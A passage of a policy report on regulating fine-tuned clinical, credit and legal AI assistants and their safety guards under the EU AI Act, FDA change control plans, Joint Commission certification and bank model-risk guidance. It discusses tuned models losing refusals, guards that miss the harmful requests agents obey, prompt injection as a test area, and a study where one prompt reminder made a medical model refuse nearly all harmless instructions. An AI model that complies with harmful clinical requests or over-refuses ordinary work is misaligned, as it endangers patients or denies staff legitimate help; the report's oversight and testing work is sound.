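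The Act instead puts most safety duties on high-risk systems. That makes sense for a hospital assistant, because the danger depends on what the assistant can do and which checks surround it, but it leaves a gap for agents that aren't high-risk. The booking-support models that Choudhari and Singh tuned lost most of their refusals, yet a company running one would probably face neither set of duties.

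Endal and colleagues describe two ways to deal with the uncertainty. A cautious organisation documents every modification as if the duties applied, while a pragmatic one does so only if the model's behaviour or risks have clearly changed or the modification crosses the compute threshold. The cautious approach adds very little work for a hospital, which needs the same records of data, settings and model versions for its before-and-after tests.

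### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that other EU safety law covers and that needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in employment, education and credit.

The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates.

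| Fine-tuned system | Probable status | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital assistant that proposes drug orders | High-risk, if medical-device law requires an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Bank assistant that assesses people's creditworthiness | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Company tool that ranks job applicants | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
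| Law firm assistant that drafts contracts | Not high-risk | – |

Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. An assistant that the hospital introduces in 2027 could therefore lose its exemption if it is fine-tuned in 2029. A recital of the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the hospital would need to apply the test described below. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, which may affect many public hospitals.

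On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying AI systems as high-risk. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect the guidelines to influence regulators even though they aren't strictly binding. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that the draft also covers connected AI systems and agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A hospital therefore probably can't avoid the high-risk duties by splitting its assistant into several smaller agents.

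But the draft deals only with classification (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which it doesn't appear to have done as of early December 2026.

### How an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system

Article 25 of the Act lists three ways an organisation can take over the provider's role for a system someone else supplied. An organisation that builds its own system is the provider from the start, because using the system itself counts as putting it into service.

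| What the organisation does | Its role |
|---|---|
| Builds a high-risk assistant from an open model and uses it under its own name | Provider from the start |
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system it bought | Becomes the provider |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which stays high-risk | Becomes the provider |
| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | Becomes the provider |
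| Uses a high-risk system as supplied, for its stated purpose | Deployer |

The hospital in this report built its assistant, so it is in the first row. It doesn't have to decide whether its first round of fine-tuning was a modification, because it must assess the tuned system.

It can be hard to tell whether a system's purpose has changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat assistant for all its staff. If the company builds a tool on the assistant to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes none of the model's weights. If human-resources staff only use the assistant to summarise CVs and then rank the applicants themselves, it is unclear whether the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

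The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, design it for human oversight, and make it accurate and robust. Before release, the system needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against these requirements. A bank can generally assess its own credit system, but a medical device often needs a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to do these checks. The provider must also monitor the system once it is in use.

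A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, watch how it performs, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

### When fine-tuning is a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system goes on the market or into service, that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the organisation keeps the modified system for its own use.

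As an exception, changes to a system that continues to learn after release aren't substantial modifications if the provider decided on them in advance and the initial assessment covered them. A provider can define what the assessment covers with a change control plan, which states the changes the provider may make and how it will test each one.

Suppose a hospital buys an approved assistant and tunes it on its own letters to match its style. The purpose is the same, so the question is whether the tuning affects compliance. Schnurr condenses the Blue Guide, the EU's general guidance on product rules, into a rule of thumb. A modification is substantial if the product needs extra safeguards afterwards because the change made it riskier, introduced a new danger or went beyond what the first risk assessment covered. If the supplier's risk assessment assumed that the assistant would refuse to file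 an order without a dose, and the tuned version fills in a dose by itself, the hospital has probably made a substantial modification.

This test fits safety drift much better than the compute rule does, but the hospital can't apply it before training. The amount and subject of the data don't reliably predict how refusals will change, so the hospital has to tune a copy, test it away from patients, and only then decide whether it needs a new assessment. If it deploys the tuned assistant before doing this, it may already have become the provider of an unassessed system.

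Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples, and to exclude routine updates from the definition. Otherwise, organisations might avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which could benefit from a narrow definition. But the paper also suggests a periodic check on the combined effect of many small changes. This seems worth the extra work for fine-tuned agents, since a hospital that retrains its agent every month could lose a percentage point off its refusal rate each time, with no single change large enough to stop a release.

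### Retraining only the guard

The definition covers changes to the whole system, so retraining only the guard can be a substantial modification. Schnurr lists changes that may affect compliance, including fine-tuning the model on different data, replacing guardrails, reconfiguring input or output filters, and changing safety thresholds. The list is a proposal for future guidance and has no legal force.

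Still, the conclusion follows from the definition whenever the original assessment relied on the guard. Suppose the assistant occasionally proposes an overdose, and this risk was acceptable in the original assessment because the guard caught 95% of overdoses. If the retrained guard catches only 80%, four times as many overdoses get through, and the system no longer matches its assessment. If it catches 97% and nothing else gets worse, retraining looks more like maintenance, which the Blue Guide doesn't normally treat as a substantial modification.

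The hospital has to measure this with the agent and guard running together, because a guard that improves on its own test can still miss more of the requests the agent obeys. If the hospital needs a new assessment, it can reuse tests of anything the modification didn't affect, under the Blue Guide. For example, it could keep its results on the agent's writing but would have to repeat the dangerous-order tests on the whole system.

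A guard might itself be a high-risk system. Under the definition that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A guard that stops overdoses meets this definition, at least when it is part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment, but a filter for rude messages does not.

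Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent and guard come from different suppliers. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and others use the score to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm levels on the ward. The first supplier recalibrates its system under an approved plan, which doesn't count as a substantial modification. But the ward system may then perform worse, because it now receives scores unlike those used to validate it. Updating an agent could likewise worsen the performance of a guard that had only processed the old agent's drafts. The Act doesn't make clear who would be responsible for the combined failure, so a hospital should settle this in its contracts.

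### Medical-device law already applies

The hospital can't wait for the AI Act's 2028 date to deal with these questions, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021 and has its own rule on modifications. Anyone who changes a device's intended purpose, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that tunes an approved clinical assistant today could become its manufacturer under that rule.

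A hospital assistant that only tidies the wording of letters may not be a medical device, but software that informs treatment decisions usually is, and usually needs assessment by a notified body. A hospital can make a device for its own patients without that assessment if it meets several conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. An assistant made this way would arguably not be high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, because that article covers only products that must undergo an outside assessment. The hospital should get its regulator's view before relying on this argument.

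From August 2028, providers of high-risk medical devices will follow the assessment route in device law, and that single procedure will also cover the AI Act's requirements. The July 2026 regulation moved machinery largely out of the AI Act and into its own safety law, but it left medical devices under both the AI Act and device law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where AI Act requirements can be limited because a product law already gives equal protection, so some of the overlap may disappear.

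### What a hospital can demand from its suppliers

The information a hospital can demand depends on what it bought and what role it has.

| Information | Who must provide it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, known risks, and later changes covered by the initial assessment | The provider of a high-risk system, to its deployers | – |
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, and the type and origin of the training data | The provider of a general-purpose model, to organisations that build systems on it | Most models under a free and open-source licence |
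| Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing | The original provider of a system, to an organisation that takes over its role | Suppliers that clearly ruled out changing the system into a high-risk one |
| Other information and help needed to comply with the Act | Suppliers of models, tools and components, under a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system | Free and open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models |

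The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market at that date. The duties in the other three rows take effect at the same time as the high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, a hospital has to obtain this information by contract. The July 2026 regulation added the specific items in the third row and made breaches of the duties in the last two rows punishable by fines.

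Providers of open models are mostly exempt from giving documentation to organisations that build on them, but the duty to make a written agreement has no such exemption for general-purpose models. A large developer is unlikely to negotiate with every hospital that downloads its weights, and the Act doesn't explain how this should work. An open guard is probably outside both duties, since a model that can only label text as safe or unsafe isn't general-purpose. Schnurr also finds it unclear whether a supplier that has ruled out high-risk use still has to make the written agreement.

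None of these lists specifically mentions refusal rates or the effects of fine-tuning. The hospital should therefore ask for both in the contract, along with the exact version of the starting model, the right to keep a copy, and notice before a hosted model changes. Schnurr notes that the Act has few rules on how companies tell each other about modifications, and apparently no duty for a modifier to inform the original provider. A hospital that tunes a bought assistant should tell the supplier anyway, because the supplier may otherwise release an update it has never tested with the hospital's changes.

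Even a fully cooperative supplier can't know how fine-tuning on the hospital's own records will change the model. The hospital has to measure how often the tuned agent obeys harmful clinical requests, which of those requests its guard misses, and how many ordinary orders the agent and guard block. If the hospital has become the provider, those results belong in its technical documentation. If it believes its tuning wasn't a substantial modification, they are the main evidence it can show a regulator who disagrees.

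## Certification, and changes made after approval

The hospital's test results are for one version of its agent working with one version of its guard, and both will change. Staff will want to retrain the agent on new letters, correct the guard's mistakes and move to a newer starting model. Whether an approval still applies after these changes depends on what it covers.

| Approval | What it covers | Effect of retraining the agent or guard |
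|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety tests of the starting model | One set of weights | The results no longer describe the model in use |
| US clearance of a medical device | A finished product for a stated use, plus any changes approved in advance | The manufacturer may need a new clearance |
| Joint Commission AI certification | A hospital's procedures for using AI | None, because it was never evidence about the model |
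| A bank's own validation | One model in one use | The bank decides whether to validate again |

Earlier safety test results don't carry over to a model retrained with the same recipe, because the random seed alone can change how often a tuned model complies with harmful requests. If the hospital retrains only the guard, its tests of the agent alone are still valid, but it needs to retest the agent and guard together.

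### Which clinical assistants fall outside US device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress excluded certain software that supports clinical decisions. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out, the software must meet four conditions:

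1. It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026, FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software. It now generally won't enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the tool meets the other conditions (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

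An assistant that offers a doctor two antibiotics, with reasons and sources, may fall outside medical device rules. The rules generally do cover an assistant that advises patients, as the training provider CITI Program notes. The hospital assistant files orders, which goes beyond making recommendations, so that function probably counts as a device.

The fourth condition is hard to apply to language models because the reasons a model writes may not be what determined its answer. Fine-tuning could also accidentally change an assistant's legal status. If the hospital trains it on terse orders and it stops giving reasons, doctors can no longer review the basis for its recommendations.

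### How a predetermined change control plan works

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get specific changes authorised in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts, which FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

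1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often it will happen. FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release each change. It includes pass marks set in advance.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

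Several details of FDA's protocol apply well to safety drift, although FDA didn't write it with refusals in mind. Under the protocol, the tests should cover both what the change is meant to improve and anything else it might affect, which for a tuned assistant would include refusals.

The manufacturer should also compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Under the hospital's release rule, an agent can pass if its measured refusal rate has fallen by up to about 1.7 percentage points. If the hospital retrained its agent monthly and compared each version only with the previous one, the refusal rate could fall by 1.5 points a month, from 90% to 72% over a year. Comparison with the original would stop the second release, because its refusal rate would already be 3 points lower.

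If a version fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that change. It may test again only if the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. This makes it harder to keep retesting until a version passes.

A plan can also allow different changes at different sites, if it explains which local conditions justify them. In principle, a supplier could thus get approval to tune its assistant separately at each hospital. But the changes must stay within the device's intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the product.

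### FDA's position on generative models

FDA's examples of change control plans include software that analyses skin lesions and software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. Both have far fewer possible inputs and outputs than an assistant that reads and writes free text. In August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for views and sets no policy. The comment period closed on 19 October, and FDA doesn't appear to have issued guidance on the subject as of early December. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years.

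Under the proposals, the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, whatever tests the model's developer had done. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA paper as specifying the device "as configured and intended to be deployed". For the hospital assistant, the device would include the guard and the system prompt.

The paper proposes ten areas for testing, and the manufacturer would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. Four are especially relevant here:

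- resisting attempts to push the device outside its role, including prompt injection, without refusing too much
- calculating doses from a patient's weight or kidney function
- giving consistent answers when someone repeats or rewords a request
- for agents, noticing tool errors and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action

Manufacturers could retest a modified device on the same abilities, perhaps under a change control plan. FDA also asks how manufacturers should handle updates from the developer of the underlying model. Model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including promises to give notice of updates, but the device manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product is safe.

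The FDA has cleared at least one device with a language model that talks to patients. UpDoc, a diabetes app cleared in December 2025, guides patients through insulin adjustments under a plan set by their doctor. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm determines the dose. Retraining the model therefore can't change the dosing rules, but the model could still misunderstand a patient or explain the dose badly.

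### The Joint Commission's certification

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare in June 2026. Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, writes that a hospital must show that it manages data effectively, reduces risk and bias, carries out monitoring and safety evaluation, and educates staff. The certification builds on guidance that the Joint Commission published in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit. That guidance also covers reporting safety events, according to Yoo, Ratican and colleagues in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

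The programme doesn't certify AI products or judge whether a particular use is appropriate, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) explains. A hospital could keep its certificate even if retraining made its agent much less safe, as long as its procedures still met the standard.

Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first health system to earn the certificate. The health system says in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) that every AI tool "gets traced like a hospital survey". In an ordinary survey, inspectors follow a patient's care from department to department. Tracing an AI tool this way might reveal that nobody had tested its latest version, but the inspectors wouldn't test it themselves.

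### Banks and law firms

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act against unsafe practices, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative tools remain subject to a bank's general duties on risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

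The guidance therefore covers an older statistical credit score but not a bank's tuned credit-risk assistant. It is less clear whether the guidance covers guards, because a guard is usually a generative model used as a classifier.

Even so, a bank could reasonably apply three of the principles to a tuned assistant. It would normally validate a model before first use, then revalidate it at a frequency that depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. It would validate a supplier's model even without access to the code or data. It would also assess the combined risk of models that rely on the same data or assumptions, such as an agent and a guard tuned on the same loan records. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which is critical review by independent experts with enough authority to force changes.

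Lawyers are responsible for checking the tools they use. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advises them to understand the limits of generative tools and to verify the output as far as the tool and the task require. A lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries against a small set of contracts may not need to check every later summary by hand. By the same logic, a firm that retrains the tool should repeat the check. The opinion also says lawyers should get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from it and could disclose it. Tuning a model on client files raises the same concern, since Szep and colleagues found that tuned models can expose personal data from their training inputs.

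### A safety argument for the hospital assistant

None of these schemes gives the hospital a complete safety argument for its own assistant, so the hospital has to build one. A safety argument breaks the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a stated use into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Here the conclusion might be that release 12 is safe enough to propose drug orders on adult wards if a clinician confirms each order.

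| Claim | Evidence | Changes that make the evidence out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The tuned agent handles harmful and incomplete orders about as well as the starting model | Tests of both agents with the same tools and requests, including missing doses and harmless twins | New training, prompt or tools |
| The guard gives valid verdicts, catches harmful items and raises a tolerable number of false alarms | Separate tests on general harm, clinical harm and ordinary messages | New training, categories, threshold or software |
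| Fewer than 1% of dangerous orders get past the agent and guard together | 300 whole-system tests without a failure, and a comparison of old and new pairings | Any change to either one |
| Dose-checking software and clinicians catch most of the remaining errors | Tests of the dose rules, and a trial with planted errors | New dose rules, or a heavier workload for clinicians |
| Staff can notice a failure in use and reverse it quickly | Practice alarms and a rollback drill | New hosting arrangements or staff |

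The hospital can't deduce the third claim from the first two. Karne found that guards tend to miss the same requests that the model answers, so the hospital has to test the model and guard together.

The fourth claim needs evidence because a clinician who has confirmed 200 correct orders may approve the next one without reading it. The hospital could add 50 wrong orders to a training copy of its system and count how many of them clinicians catch during a normal workload. If they catch 30, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from roughly 45% to 74%, so the argument shouldn't depend on clinicians catching nearly every wrong order.

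Someone who didn't build the assistant should look for gaps in the argument, a practice bank regulators call "effective challenge." That reviewer should see the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

Every release needs a single number that identifies everything the hospital tested together:

- the starting model, the LoRA adapter and the guard's weights, each with a hash (a short code calculated from the file, which in practice changes whenever the file does)
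- the system prompt, the tools and the date of the document collection
- the guard's category list and alarm threshold
- the dose-checking rules
- the serving software and its numerical precision, since a fault there may explain Granite Guardian's collapse
- the test sets, the judge's version and the results

Without this record, staff could easily run an untested combination. Three versions of the agent and three of the guard make nine pairs, and the hospital may have tested only a few.

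### A draft change control plan

The hospital can now decide how much evidence each kind of change requires. A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases with known correct results to check that nothing has broken. A full retest repeats all the release tests on the agent, the guard and the two together.

| Change | What the hospital must do first |
|---|---|
| Replace a page in the drug list | Regression tests, including questions about that page |
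| Update the server software without changing any weights | Regression tests, including the share of valid guard verdicts |
| Lower the guard's threshold so that it blocks more | Regression tests and a new count of false alarms |
| Retrain the agent on new records by the approved method | Full retest |
| Retrain the guard, change its categories or raise its threshold | Full retest |
| Edit the agent's system prompt | Full retest |
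| Repair the agent's weights, for example by merging | Full retest |
| Move to a different starting model | New approval |
| Add a tool, a patient group or direct advice to patients | New approval |
| Remove a guard or the clinician's confirmation | New approval |
| Change the pass marks or this plan | New approval |

Even a prompt edit calls for a full retest. In Nakao and Takemoto's study, adding one reminder made a medical model refuse nearly all harmless instructions. If staff disagree about which row applies, they should use the stricter one.

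If the assistant is a medical device, the regulator must approve it again. Otherwise, a hospital committee independent of the team that built the assistant does so. An FDA plan would naturally list the changes that need a full retest, since smaller changes normally go through the manufacturer's quality system. FDA hasn't established whether it would accept repeated retraining of a language-model agent under such a plan. In the EU, a change outside what the original assessment covered may count as a substantial modification.

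The plan should describe each repeated change in more detail. An entry for retraining the agent every three months might read as follows.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Train a new LoRA adapter on recent letters and orders. The purpose, tools and starting model stay the same. |
| Data | Clinicians check the answers, and staff remove personal details. A separate team writes the test cases and keeps them out of training. |
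| Training | Start again from the original starting model, with the approved settings. Include refusals and questions about incomplete orders. |
| Testing | Run the full release tests against both the first approved release and the current one. Replace a third of the harmful requests each time. |
| Release | Use the new version on one ward for two weeks, then everywhere. Tell staff what has changed. |
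| Failure | Record the result and keep the current release. |
| Impact | List the new risks, such as outdated advice in recent letters, and the combined effect of all changes since the first release. |

Starting from the original model each round should prevent damage from building up in the weights. Replacing some of the requests makes the team less likely to gradually fit the agent to its own test. The team should run all three agents on the updated set so that it doesn't mistake harder requests for drift.

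### Monitoring the assistant in use

Release tests can't include everything that patients and staff will write. The FDA's discussion paper suggests three kinds of monitoring: repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and checking for gradual changes in performance.

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate but finds rare errors slowly. If one draft in 1,000 is dangerous and clinicians review 200 a week, they have an 18% chance of seeing at least one dangerous draft in a week and a 55% chance over four weeks. The hospital should therefore also review a separate sample of risky cases, such as opioid orders, drafts that clinicians rewrote and messages just below the guard's threshold. It shouldn't use this second sample to estimate the overall error rate.

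The guard's alarm rate can reveal a sudden fault. Suppose the guard processes 10,000 messages a week, 10 of them harmful, and raises 200 false alarms and 9 correct ones. The weekly total would usually vary by chance between about 180 and 240, so a fall to 50 or a rise to 500 needs investigation.

A normal number of alarms doesn't prove that the guard still works. If it stopped catching any harmful messages, alarms would fall only from about 209 to 200, which nobody would notice. To detect this, the hospital can send a fixed set of harmful items through a copy of the live system every night. These runs would also help reveal unannounced changes to a hosted model.

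Staff need an easy way to report wrong orders, near misses and harmless messages that the guard blocked. Each report should automatically include the release number. After one confirmed case of a dangerous order passing both the agent and the guard, automatic filing should stop while the team investigates, even if a clinician caught the order.

The hospital should keep the previous release ready and practise rolling back to it. It should normally roll back the agent and the guard together, because restoring only one may create a pair that nobody has tested. An adapter is small and easy to swap, but a provider may withdraw the old version of a hosted model. The hospital's contract with the provider should cover this, and staff must be able to work without the assistant if no safe version is available.

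FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, favours this because a study before release covers only one version in one population. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA has raised the idea for devices before but has been reluctant to adopt it.

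Monitoring after release is a poor substitute for testing how an assistant handles rare, dangerous requests. At 10 harmful messages a week, the hospital would need 30 weeks to observe 300, and patients could be hurt in the meantime. It can test 300 invented cases before release without putting anyone at risk. Replacing testing with monitoring makes more sense for problems that are common and easy to reverse, such as confusing letters.

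### Certified procedures or tested versions?

One argument for certifying procedures is the number of versions an outside body would otherwise have to test. If 1,000 hospitals each retrained an agent every month, there would be 12,000 versions a year, and many would be out of date before testing finished. A standard test also wouldn't cover each hospital's drug list, tools and patients, and suppliers might train their models to pass it. Good procedures keep working after the next update and can catch problems that no test designer thought of. They may also be more realistic for small hospitals. The Joint Commission's leaders told Olsen that they designed their certification for small rural clinics as well as major health systems.

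The case for testing every version is that procedures can't show what training did to a particular set of weights. A hospital may have a capable committee, trained staff and a careful incident process, and still install a guard that labels everything safe. An organization may also follow its procedure and run the wrong test. For example, a test of general refusals would have missed the rise in biased lending justifications that Seth and colleagues found in their credit-risk assistant. Patients who see a certificate may reasonably assume that someone has tested the software.

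FDA's change control plans combine the two approaches. The agency approves a procedure once, and under it the manufacturer must test each modified version against fixed pass marks. Because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict, a procedure without such tests isn't enough for an assistant that files drug orders.

Either the hospital or an outside body could run the tests. The hospital can do it quickly and knows its own work, but by then it has paid for the new version and wants to use it. An outside body is more independent but slower. As a workable compromise, the hospital could test every release, and the certifier could rerun the tests on a random few, using requests the hospital has never seen. The certificate could then list the releases the certifier tested.
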